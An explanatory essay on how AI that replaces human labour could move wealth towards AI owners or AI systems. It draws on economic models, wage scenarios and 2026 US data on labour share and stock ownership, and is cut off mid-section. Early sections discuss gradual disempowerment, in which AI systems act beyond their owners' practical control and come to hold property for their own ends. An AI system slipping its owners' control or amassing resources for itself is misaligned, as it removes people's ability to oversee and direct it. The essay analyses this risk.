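# How AI that replaces human labour could shift property to AI owners through lawful markets

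## The argument and the terms it needs

In most economies, people acquire property mainly by saving part of their wages and putting it into a house, a pension fund or shares in companies. Artificial intelligence (AI) that could do most paid work would cut off those wages, and economists and AI researchers have begun to ask who would then end up owning property. One answer is that ordinary, lawful sales, fees and reinvested profits would be enough to move property, over years or decades, to the people and firms that own AI, or to AI systems themselves.

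Suppose a household has two salaries and $300,000 in shares, and AI systems take over both jobs. With no other income, the household sells $60,000 of its shares each year to cover its expenses. The buyer is a company that makes its money by renting out AI systems. If the shares neither rise in value nor pay dividends, the household owns nothing after five years, though it agreed to every sale and got the market price. Some of the money it spent on food and rent has gone back to the company, because farms and shops now rent its systems to do their work. The company can use that money to buy more shares.

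The company is an AI owner, which means any person, firm or state that owns AI systems, the computers they run on, or shares in companies that own either. A pensioner whose fund holds a few Microsoft shares is therefore an AI owner, and the household may have been a small one until it sold.

### From wages to AI-held resources

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. It starts from the current economy, in which people work for wages and spend what they earn. In the United States the labour share, the fraction of national income that pays for human work, has stayed near 60% for over a century. Most of the rest is the capital share, which goes to the owners of buildings, machines and companies. Consumer spending is around 70% of US output, so what people want to buy determines most of what firms produce. In the paper's example,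 farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee for their own reasons, and customers can pay for it because they also do work that others will pay for.

Some of this steering is deliberate, as when people boycott a company or go on strike. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on the unplanned, combined effect of everyday purchases and job choices.

AI would break the link by reducing what workers earn. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move on to harder ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, for example, but someone still has to know which sum to do. An AI system may do both. If such systems can do nearly all the thinking that employers pay for, workers have no harder task to move on to and no longer receive most of the income. Households then lose most of their power as customers, unless governments redistribute on an unprecedented scale. The end point is full automation,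 meaning that machines can supply every good or service, or a close substitute, without human labour. (A robot's haircut is a close substitute for a barber's if customers will accept it.) The argument still holds somewhat short of full automation, provided wages fall too low for workers to buy assets.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms would go along with this because of competition. A company that keeps people in charge of investment and purchasing will be slower than a rival that hands those decisions to AI. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Firms that employ people must also meet minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions, while AI systems so far face few equivalents. And people who expect a job to disappear have less reason to train for it, which makes it disappear sooner.

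*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a formal model of how firms combine people and machines, contains two versions of this step. In one, firms gradually reduce their human workforce. In the other, the industry has already split into firms with only people and firms with only machines, and an improvement in AI can eliminate all the human firms at once. So the term "gradual" may describe the whole economy better than any one industry.

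The last step matters most for property, and it is also the thinnest. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to command a growing share of economic resources, and they mention that some systems might in effect own themselves. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, found little in the paper on why AI systems would own capital at all. If wages vanish, Davidson points out, all income becomes capital income, and people own the capital. A small number of people would own most of it, but the human fraction as a whole would stay where it is. Competition does not obviously help the argument here either, since an owner can let an AI system make as much money as possible, with no supervision whatever, and still own the proceeds. Suppose AI systems did draw wages. Davidson thinks that copies of them would compete those wages down to roughly the cost of the computing they run on, which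 leaves next to nothing to save. (One reply objected that the same reasoning would prove that companies can never grow, when some plainly earn more than their costs and reinvest the difference.)

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz supplies a premise that the original paper left unstated. The premise is that AI systems will increasingly act without any owner's practical control, because owners who insist on control will lose to owners who do not. This supports the conclusion that owners will lose control, but not that legal ownership will change hands, just as a manager can make every decision for a pension fund without owning it.

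In the discussion under Davidson's post, Kulveit replied in part that legal title may count for little by then. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the monarch's name, but the monarch no longer has much say in how it is used. Another commenter answered that English kings did not lose that say quietly, since one was executed and another deposed along the way.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

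Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or grow richer but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. They might live on dividends or a basic income in a booming economy while most economic activity serves purposes that have little to do with them. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford or obtain what they need. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or suppliers might stop making goods for customers with so little to spend.

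A group's wealth share is the fraction of all privately or publicly owned assets that it holds. Suppose people own $90 of a world worth $100 and, decades later, $200 of a world worth $2,000. Their wealth share has fallen from 90% to 10%, but they own more than twice as much. Whether they are better off depends on prices. If the things they need cost three times as much by then, their $200 buys what about $67 used to buy, so they are poorer in absolute terms, though not yet going without. A falling wealth share is therefore not by itself evidence that anyone is getting poorer.

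### Two kinds of owner

An AI owner is a person, or an institution that people control. A property-holding AI is an AI system that holds assets for its own ends, in its own name or through a legal entity it controls. A system that ran a company and spent the profits on its own projects would meet this definition, but one that manages a trust and pays the income to a retired teacher does not.

Inequality among people and a shrinking human share of property can leave most people with the same amount. Suppose ten people have $10 each, and total wealth then grows from $100 to $1,000. In one case, one person ends up with $910 and the other nine still have $10 each, so people own everything but very unequally. In the other, all ten still have $10 each and AI systems own the remaining $900, so people are perfectly equal but together own only a tenth of the total.

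Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, draw a similar contrast using an economic framework. They track the fraction of capital and of AI that outsiders own, and note that inequality inside a country is the same whether those outsiders are foreigners or autonomous AI systems. When people own the AI firms and machines can do every essential task, inequality among people rises. When AI systems accumulate their own capital and still respect human property, the AI-owned fraction of capital tends towards 100%, while inequality among people may rise at first and then decline. This second outcome is better read as a scenario than as a result, because Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave saving behaviour unspecified. People who saved as large a part of their income as the AI systems, and earned the same return, would keep a constant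 share of capital.

Since measured inequality can move in opposite directions in the two cases, evidence about one is a poor guide to the other. Writers on the subject still confuse them. After publishing *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, its author had to add a note explaining that the main worry was humanity's collective position, not inequality between people. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.) A clearer example comes from the discussion under Davidson's post, where a defender of the original paper observed that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in the leading private AI companies. Another participant replied that AI systems faced at least as high a barrier. Davidson reasonably concluded that such rules favour the people who are allowed to invest, at the expense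 of everyone else and of AI systems.

Much of the disagreement between economists and their critics stems from this choice of owner. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that after full automation, unless capital is heavily taxed, nearly everything would eventually belong to whichever of the initially wealthiest people, or their heirs, saved and invested most. In their account, AI systems do the work and give investment advice but own almost no property. Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, lists this as one of several assumptions their essay never states. Mowshowitz accepts that the conclusion follows from those assumptions by simple arithmetic, but expects AI systems to end up with all the capital if they are allowed to own it. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit asks economists to state whether AI systems own capital in their models, and suggests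 counting spending by AI systems as consumption.

Legal scholars have faced the same question about AI systems that own property themselves. A reader of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a proposal to give AI systems some private-law rights, asked whether capable systems with property rights would soon own all the property. The reply was that this depends on whether people would keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing anything that AI systems would want to buy. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate form for AI agents called the "A-corp", discusses the related objection that such entities could come to control much of the economy.

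### What a sale moves and what it leaves in place

If every purchase is a swap, the transfer of property through sales cannot by itself make AI owners richer or households poorer. On the day the household sells $60,000 of shares, its holdings go from $300,000 in shares to $240,000 in shares and $60,000 in cash. The company has $60,000 more in shares and $60,000 less in cash, so neither side's total wealth has changed. National accounting rules also treat sales this way. According to the United Nations (2025), in its draft of the international accounting standard, a change in the ownership of an asset almost always has a matching entry for the payment.

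Something else has to happen before or after the sale, and an accounting identity narrows down what it can be. In a course on national accounts, van de Ven (2022) splits any change in net worth (what someone owns minus what they owe) into three parts:

change in net worth = saving and capital transfers + holding gains or losses + other changes in volume

Saving is income minus consumption. Capital transfers include large one-off gifts. Holding gains are changes in the price of what someone already owns. The last term covers events such as a flood that destroys a house. Gifts and disasters aside, lawful market dealings can shift holdings from households towards AI owners or AI systems through five channels.

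1. Lost wages. A household that used to save $10,000 a year from its pay stops adding to its assets.
2. Spending out of assets. The household consumes $60,000 more than its income, and its wealth falls by that amount. Its spending rate, the fraction of its wealth that it consumes each year instead of reinvesting, is 20% in the first year. A billionaire who consumes $1 million a year has a spending rate of 0.1%.
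3. Unequal returns. The household's fund grows by 5% in a year and the AI company's assets by 15%. Both are richer, and the household's share is smaller.
4. Rents. A rent is income above what competition would allow, earned from something scarce or hard to copy. If one firm has the only AI model that can do a certain job, and charges $100 for a service that competitors would sell for $20, then $80 of the price is rent.
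5. New wealth that accrues to someone else. A new AI company reaches a value of $100 billion and its founders and early investors hold the shares. No household sold anything.

In the opening example, the household's account empties because the household loses wages and spends its assets. Unequal returns and new wealth can shrink its share of total wealth even if its own holdings stay the same or grow, so "transfer" describes them only loosely. Rents have both effects, since they take money from the customers who pay them and increase the owner's wealth relative to everyone else's.

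### What the argument assumes

How much property these channels shift depends on four assumptions. The first is that machines can replace labour almost everywhere. Economists measure how easily firms can replace labour with capital by the elasticity of substitution. When it is above 1, accumulating capital raises capital's share of income; when it is below 1, accumulating capital lowers that share. Trammell and Patel illustrate the second case with hammers. A third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands, and as long as using a hammer takes a hand, more hammers make hands more valuable. In the framework of Growiec and colleagues, if even some essential tasks still require a person, AI's share of income eventually shrinks towards zero.

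AI owners would also have to save more than other people, or earn more on what they own. Trammell and Patel accept that if everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no sudden losses, income inequality after full automation would become very high but then stop rising.

For property to shift this way, ownership of the firms that replace human labour would have to stay with a few people or pass to AI systems. If every citizen held an equal and lasting stake in those firms, they could all lose their wages without having to sell their homes.

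Finally, property law would have to remain in force. A lawful transfer excludes expropriation, which means taking property without the owner's consent or fair payment, whether by force or by a new law. A government that cancelled a company's shares and paid nothing would be expropriating the shareholders. The courts that let the AI company keep what it bought would also protect whatever the household still owned.

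It also leaves legislatures free to tax and regulate, and here the disagreement is about politics. *How to Count AIs* argues that people will still vote for representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that votes will carry as much weight once a state is funded by taxes on AI profits and no longer needs its citizens' work. They argue that redistribution by governments would move the danger to the state without removing it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback in their account reinforces the decline, and that a society heading for ruin would be expected to produce conflict and organised resistance. The objection has some historical support. *Global Wealth Accumulation and Ownership Patterns, 1800-2025* (2025), a World Inequality Lab study, found very large differences in ownership across countries and periods. It attributes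 them largely to ideology, institutions and the balance of power, and less to technology and economics alone.

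## How income moves from wages to capital

When a machine takes over a job, the money that paid the worker stays in the economy. Some goes to the machine's owner, some reaches customers as lower prices, and some goes to other workers whom the machine makes more productive. The split depends mostly on whether machines replace people or need people to run them, and economists have a standard formula for it.

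### The formula and a worked example

The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function relates an economy's output Y to its capital K and its labour L:

Y = [a K^ρ + (1 − a) L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The parameter a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of capital in production, and ρ, which is at most 1, is a measure of how well capital can replace labour.

In a competitive market, firms pay for an hour of machine time what the last such hour adds to output, and they pay workers on the same principle. Differentiating the function gives a K^(ρ−1) Y^(1−ρ) for capital and (1 − a) L^(ρ−1) Y^(1−ρ) for labour. Multiply each by the amount in use, divide one by the other, and Y drops out:

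capital income / labour income = a/(1 − a) × (K/L)^ρ

The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). At an elasticity of 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of machine time leads firms to use 2% more capital per worker. The exponent ρ is positive when the elasticity is above 1 and negative when it is below 1, so an elasticity of 1 separates a rising capital share from a falling one.

Suppose capital receives 40% of income and labour 60%, a ratio of 0.67, and capital per worker then rises tenfold. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, ρ is −1, so the ratio falls to a tenth of its initial value and capital's share drops to about 6%. If the elasticity is 2, ρ is 0.5, so the ratio is multiplied by the square root of ten, reaching 2.1, and capital's share rises to about 68%.

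| Elasticity | ρ | Capital share after the tenfold rise | Hourly wage, as a multiple of the starting wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 6% | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 40% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 68% | 1.9 |
| Infinite | 1 | 87% | 1.0 |

The wage column matters more than the share column to a household that buys assets out of its pay. At an elasticity of 2, workers end up with less than a third of all income but earn nearly twice as much per hour. Wages don't fall in any row because, with this function, adding more machines of an existing kind can never lower them. Wages can fall only if the technology changes so that machines can do things that only people could do before.

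### Piketty's claim and the case against it

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that, without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war interrupts it or an heir squanders the fortune. The rich save a larger part of their income, and they earn higher returns because a big fund can hire better managers. Piketty's evidence on returns includes American university endowments, the larger of which earned higher rates of return between 1980 and 2010.

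Concentrated ownership produces much income inequality only if the asset earns a lot of income. Trammell and Patel point out that two private firms grow 60% to 80% of America's carrots, which makes almost no difference to inequality. Piketty's argument therefore also needed capital's share of income to rise as the rich accumulated more capital, which requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1.

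Most economists thought capital was not highly substitutable for labour. Trammell and Patel cite a review by Knoblach and colleagues (2019) of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence for this view, at least for the United States. Among countries at the technological frontier, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares, as expected if the elasticity of substitution is below 1. Inventors mostly look for ways to save labour, which suggests that labour is the scarcer input. Growth in the leading economies has also been roughly steady for centuries, whereas if capital could already do without workers, accumulation alone could sustain growth and each new technology could permanently speed it up.

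Piketty found that Britain and France had less capital relative to output in the mid-20th century, and that capital's share of income dipped in those years when it should have risen. Trammell and Patel offer several other explanations for the dip, including the heavy regulation of capital at the time. They also cite Rognlie (2014), who corrects for depreciation and prices, excludes housing, and finds that the anomaly disappears.

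In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025, Trammell and Patel accept all of this about the past but argue that full automation would reverse it. They compare capital to oases in a desert, where a few owners can charge a great deal for water. If the owners all keep digging, the price falls faster than the quantity rises, and their combined income shrinks. Machines have followed this pattern because each one needed somebody to run it. Robots that can build and run other robots would stay useful as they multiplied, and their owners' share of income would rise towards 100%. If AI instead makes workers vastly more productive but some important goods still need people, Trammell and Patel expect demand for labour to soar, and the labour share could rise.

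All 2,419 estimates come from economies in which people had to operate the machines, so they are weak evidence about machines that need no operator. They do show that a reversal would depart from the past trend and so cannot be predicted by extrapolating it.

### Does a rising share have to reach 100%?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that AI will make it easy to substitute capital for labour and so raise capital's share of income, but thinks Trammell and Patel jump from there to a share of 100%. A share that rises from 30% to 70% and stops there is a very different outcome.

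The argument uses supply and demand. Firms will pay less for each additional machine because each adds less value than the one before. Savers will pay for new machines only while the return covers depreciation plus some reward for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3% to 5% a year. Capital stops growing once the return falls to that level. Labour's share can vanish only if the return always stays above it, however much capital accumulates.

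Fast progress in AI keeps the return on machines high by making them better at replacing people, but it also makes last year's machines obsolete, which raises the return they must earn to attract investment. If cutting-edge hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return on top of that, the hardware has to earn 33% a year.

In the worked example, accumulation could stop before capital takes all income. At an elasticity of 2, the return on capital cannot fall below 40% of its starting level. Suppose machines initially earn 15% a year, wear costs 5%, and savers want 4% on top. The return could in principle fall to 6%, but savers stop adding machines when it reaches 9%. By then, capital per worker is nine times its starting level, and capital's share settles at two thirds. An elasticity above 1 is therefore not enough to take the share to 100%.

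When substitution is perfect, as in the last row of the table, the wage is unchanged. A worker is then worth what it costs to have a machine do the same job, and pay falls to zero only if that cost does. The algebra therefore does not support Albrecht's claim that perfect substitution would make labour worthless however much capital there was.

### Wages that rise before they collapse

The analysis so far has held technology fixed while capital accumulated, but *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) lets it change. The paper divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine would need for each. Machines can do every task below a moving threshold, and only people can do the rest. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, so one task cannot easily replace another.

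Wages rise at first. Machines take over the simple tasks, people concentrate on the others, and output grows because labour was the scarce input. But further automation crowds the same number of workers into fewer tasks. Eventually there are too many workers for those tasks, and some have to return to work that machines can also do, at a wage equal to the cost of using a machine.

In the model, this happens when machines can do a fraction K/(K + L) of all tasks, assuming one unit of capital does as much work as one worker. With ten units of capital per worker, the fraction is 10/11, or 91%. Korinek and Suh work through this case with an elasticity of 0.2. Wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% starting at about 83%. After the fall, capital earns ten times as much as labour.

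The elasticity does not appear in K/(K + L). Strong complementarity makes wages rise for longer but then fall further. The historical estimates are therefore somewhat less reassuring, because a low elasticity protects workers only while enough tasks remain that machines cannot do.

Korinek and Suh also simulated four scenarios, each starting from a labour share of 66%. They took the 20-year and 5-year timelines from a 2023 forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI.

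| Scenario | Assumption | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | They rise with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task after 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
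| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | They collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

In the baseline case, output eventually grows by 18% a year while pay stagnates. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), a plainer account of the same scenarios, describes a dramatic decline in labour's share of income as this happens. It adds that wages may fall even if the economy never reaches full automation, provided automation proceeds fast enough.

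Korinek and Suh describe wages as depending on a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, since new machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. With the paper's parameter values, if some tasks always remain for humans, wages keep growing as long as machines take over less than 18% of the remaining tasks each year. Below 9%, faster automation makes wages grow faster.

However, this good outcome can disappear if production also relies on a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals. When Korinek and Suh add such a resource and give it 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and by year 25 they are no higher than the return on machines. The fixed resource lowers the return on new capital, so savers stop accumulating capital and automation outpaces capital accumulation.

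Korinek and Suh assume that capital earns 50% a year, before depreciation, after full automation. Capital grows without limit in their simulations because this return exceeds their hurdle of 14%, and it would exceed even Albrecht's hurdle of 33%. With a much lower return, capital would not grow without limit. Much of the disagreement about the labour share therefore depends on the assumed return.

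### What a worker earns when computers can do the job

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) looks at the long run, when AI can do any job with a finite amount of computing and the supply of computing keeps growing. It divides work into two types. Bottleneck work is work the economy needs more of to keep growing. Suggested examples include producing energy, food and scientific research. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. Crafts, hospitality and literature may be of this type.

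In this model, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work. If only people did some of it, the limited supply of workers would hold back the rest of the economy, and their wages would rise until automating that work became profitable. People may keep some of the supplementary work.

In both kinds of job, the cost of computing limits pay. If a computer needs five units of computing, at $2 each, to do an hour of a translator's work, nobody will pay the translator more than $10 an hour. People who still do supplementary jobs earn less than this limit, because otherwise firms would automate the work.

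The labour share therefore cannot exceed the human part of the world's total computing capacity, and it falls towards zero as the number of computers grows. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain, about 10^21 for all existing computers, and perhaps 10^54 for computers in the distant future. Eight billion brains come to at least 8 × 10^25 operations a second, some 80,000 times the capacity of existing computers. On these figures, the ceiling is still far too high to force the labour share down. If AI systems could do people's work with far less computing than a brain uses, the ceiling would force the share down much sooner, and the ceiling on each person's pay would also be lower.

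Restrepo also argues that workers' total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If a small part of the workforce moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, they would earn the old wages there. If that were more than they could earn outside, moving them would raise the economy's output, and a competitive economy would already have done so. The argument fails if production also needs land or energy, because the zone would then have to bid against the AI economy for them. Restrepo expects the resulting losses to be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of both. Income from wages and land together would still rise, but that would be little help to a worker who owns no land.

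Restrepo's result is consistent with the collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because it starts from an economy with no computing at all. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, the wage when machines can do every task equals the wage when they can do none, if other technology stands still. The collapse is a fall from the peak in between, and their simulations begin with machines already doing 61% of tasks. Wages could therefore fall below today's level without violating Restrepo's guarantee.

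Other technology may well improve. When Restrepo lets AI do scientific research, the equation for output implies that wages rise with productivity. The labour share still goes to zero, because the amount of computing also grows.

Wages adjust gradually if firms know how to automate a job but lack the computing power to do it. If computing power is plentiful but firms don't yet know how to automate a skill fully, pay for that skill drops suddenly when someone works out how to automate its last task.

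### Comparative advantage

A common objection is that people will always have something to trade. Under the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo formulated in the early 19th century, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can produce 20 reports or 10 meals, and a person can produce 1 report or 2 meals. The machine's owner gives up 2 reports for each meal the machine makes, while a person gives up only half a report per meal. The owner therefore does better by keeping the machine on reports and buying some meals from people.

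That much is correct, but it does not determine the wage. Nobody will pay a person more to make two meals than it would cost to have a machine make them, which is the price of 12 minutes of machine time. If machine time costs $50 an hour, a person who makes two meals an hour earns at most $10 an hour. If it costs $1 an hour, the person earns at most 20 cents an hour, even though the comparative advantage is just as large.

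Meals would get cheaper too, so an hour's pay could still buy two of them. But machines cannot make some things cheaper, above all land. Rent of $800 a month takes 80 hours to earn at $10 an hour and 4,000 hours at $0.20 an hour, and a month has about 730 hours. Comparative advantage guarantees that some trade will be worthwhile, but it does not guarantee that anyone will earn enough from it to live on.

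Comparative advantage does not guarantee that people and machines will do different things. Restrepo points out that when one trading partner is very large, it makes both goods, and its costs set their prices. Ricardo also changed his mind about machinery. Krugman (2026), in *Technology, Capital and Skills*, recounts that Ricardo dismissed workers' fears before Parliament in 1819 but admitted by 1821 that his position had changed considerably.

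### Work that stays human

A stronger reply is that some work will stay human, because the law requires it or because customers want a person. Suppose people always spend 20% of their income on services that only humans provide. Labour's share of income then cannot fall below about 20%, and total pay in those services grows tenfold if the economy does. Korinek and Suh call such work, including that of priests and judges, "nostalgic jobs", and find that enough of it could keep wages growing even when machines could technically do everything.

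The main question is whether the 20% would hold. Full automation needs only a close substitute for each human service. Trammell and Patel count a substitute as close enough if spending does not shift rapidly towards the human version as the machine version becomes plentiful. Restrepo takes a similar view of therapists and doctors. An AI therapist's perfect knowledge of the patient and availability at any hour might make up for its not being human, and few parents would refuse the best diagnosis for a sick child because a machine had made it.

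This argument is persuasive for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well. It is less so for judges, priests and live concerts, where people partly want a human to do the work. Restrepo expects hospitality and live performance to stay largely human, though without rising pay. That forecast assumes that enough computing can replace any human work at a finite cost. If a law reserves a job for people, or customers will not accept a machine at any price, Restrepo's ceiling on pay no longer applies.

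This offers ordinary workers only limited reassurance, for two reasons. First, if most other wages have collapsed, the customers for human services will mainly be people who live on capital income, so pay would depend on how much those people want to be served by humans. Second, total wages can hold up while being divided very unevenly. In Korinek and Suh's model with differing skills, a shrinking group of star workers earns more and more while the labour of most workers loses value.

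### The labour share in 2026

Workers' share of US nonfarm business output fell to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest level since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The share peaked at 66.2% in 1960 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026) and was 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). The near-constant 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite describes the 20th century better than the years since.

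By a second measure, employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) noted that 2026 could become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

Hourly pay rose by 0.7% after inflation over the year to the third quarter, while output per hour rose by 2.4%. Nonfinancial corporations' profit per unit of output grew by 18.7% over the same year. Workers are getting a smaller share of a growing total, as in the third row of the table of elasticities.

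How much of this comes from AI is in dispute. *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that economists disagree about how much weaker bargaining power, automation and changes in how businesses record income each contribute. Changes in recording would include owners of small firms taking profits instead of a salary, which lowers the measured labour share even though nobody has lost work. Phillips emphasises bargaining and writes that labour's position has worsened markedly in the past five years.

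AI can explain at most about 4 of the 11 percentage points that the labour share has lost since early 2000. The share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so at least 7 points had gone long before firms could buy anything like today's AI systems. Other changes since then may also explain some of the remaining 4. AI spending has not yet brought fast growth either. Fortune (2026) quotes Jon Hilsenrath, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter who now advises hedge funds, on the contrast between booming investment and modest growth in output.

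Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, agrees that labour's share of income was falling rapidly before the AI boom but expects AI to speed up the decline, in a way that does not depend on AI replacing workers. Spending on data centres is crowding out investment in housing and manufacturing. A data centre uses an enormous amount of capital and employs very few people, while the same money put into a factory or an office building would employ many more. Demand for labour therefore falls even if the AI systems turn out to be disappointing. Krugman expects slower wage growth, and conceivably falling real wages, but probably not mass unemployment.

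If Krugman is right, some of the recent fall could reverse when the building boom ends, whereas a fall caused by machines taking over tasks would not. The rise in hourly pay does not show which is happening, because wages in Korinek and Suh's model also rise in the years before they collapse. A better warning sign would be pay falling in one occupation after another while output keeps growing.

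## Who can buy into the growth of AI firms

A household that expects machines to take over its jobs could buy shares in the firms that stand to profit. If it owned the same small fraction of every asset in the economy and reinvested at the same rate as everyone else, its share of total wealth would stay the same whatever happened to wages. How many people could do this depends on what they own when automation arrives and whether they can buy shares in the fastest-growing firms.

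### What Americans own now

In 2023, the wealthiest 1% of US households held 54% of household-owned public stock and the bottom half held 1%, according to Trammell and Patel. The newest official figures are 50.9% and 0.6%, from Federal Reserve (US central bank) data reported in International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026). The last column of the table covers all net worth and comes from David Beren's *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (2026).

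| Wealth group | Stock, 2023 (Trammell and Patel) | Stock, mid-2026 | All net worth, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 54% | 50.9% | 32.5% |
| Next 9% | 39% | about 37% | 36.4% |
| Next 40% | 6% | about 11% | 28.8% |
| Bottom half | 1% | 0.6% | 2.3% |

The two middle figures for stock in 2026 follow from dollar amounts. The top 1% held nearly $33 trillion, which implies a total of about $65 trillion, and the next 9% held $24 trillion, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*.

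The apparent three-point fall in the top 1%'s share of stock after 2023 comes from a data correction. In March 2024, the Federal Reserve fixed an error in its data on who owned stock, according to its *Distributional Financial Accounts*. Its corrected series, *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*, puts the top 1% at about 49% in 2023. Trammell and Patel seem to have used the older numbers, since their top two groups add up to 93%, the same figure that Axios' *The rich now own a record share of stocks* (2024) gave for the richest tenth before the correction. The next 40% held about 12% in 2023, twice what Trammell and Patel report but down from 17.2% in 1989, according to the Federal Reserve. The bottom half's figure is less certain. It was 1.1% in the Federal Reserve's previous quarterly release, and a fall to 0.6% in three months looks more like a revised estimate than heavy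 selling.

The official category also differs from what most people mean by public stock. It includes shares in privately held corporations and leaves out workplace pensions, which the bank counts separately.

Pensions are much more evenly spread. The top 1% held only 6.6% of defined-benefit pensions in early 2026, based on adding the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Benefit Pension Entitlements* to its separate figure for the top 0.1%. But these pensions promise a set income, usually based on salary and years of service, so when AI shares rise, the gain goes mainly to the employer that funds the pension. Defined-contribution accounts, such as 401(k)s, do rise with the market. Households between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles held 10.6% of the money in these accounts, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements*.

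In 2022, 58% of American families owned some stock, either directly or through retirement accounts and funds, up from 53% in 2019. But the amounts are often small. *58% of Americans Own Stocks* (David Beren, 2026) puts the median holding in the bottom half at $12,600.

### What an index fund would preserve

Trammell and Patel measure these gaps with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone's wealth consisted of shares in one fund that owned all the capital in the economy, and capital's share of income rose to 100%, incomes would become as unequal as wealth is now, with a coefficient of about 0.75. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

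Owning a slice of everything would preserve each person's share of wealth, but those shares are already very unequal, and about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Stock ownership is even more unequal. Trammell and Patel calculate a Gini coefficient of 0.9 from their four groups, and the same calculation on the 2026 figures gives 0.88, so the data error makes little difference to their argument.

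Rising stock prices can also change how wealth is divided, even when nobody trades. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reported that stocks made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000. Based on the figures in the table, if stock prices doubled and all other asset prices stayed the same, the top 1%'s share of all wealth would rise from 32.5% to about 37%. The bottom half would be about 9% richer, but its share would fall from 2.3% to 1.9%.

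The top 1%'s share of net worth is the highest since the series began in 1989. Since 2019, the wealth of the top 0.1% has more than doubled, while that of the rest of the top 1% has grown 68%, according to *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

### Why a house may gain little

The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, typically the home they live in. The richest 1% held only 12.9% of real estate in 2023, according to Basic Income Today's *The top 1% of American earners now own more wealth*. If houses rose in value along with AI companies, ordinary families would share in the growth.

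Trammell and Patel think ordinary houses mostly won't rise in value with the growth of AI firms. A cheap house doesn't help produce chips, robots or electricity. It also isn't a luxury, and the newly rich may bid up the price of a beautiful beach but won't want an ordinary house near Kansas City. Its value doesn't come mainly from scarce land either. The median American house costs $411,000, which would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana at about $920 an acre. Most of what a buyer pays for is the building, which wears out, or, in a city, being close to other people.

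Trammell and Patel also expect closeness to lose value, but their argument here is weaker. People who no longer commute may still want to live near friends, schools and restaurants, and might even pay more to do so if they have more free time. Homeowners also have a protection that doesn't depend on prices, because they don't have to pay rent after their wages stop.

Relying on one asset is risky. The bottom half's share of net worth peaked at 4.1% in 1992, fell below 1% after the housing crash of the late 2000s, and has only partly recovered.

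### Firms that stay private

A family could sell its house to buy shares, but only in companies that sell shares to the public. Trammell and Patel calculate that, excluding financial companies, the proportion of US corporate capital in private firms has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

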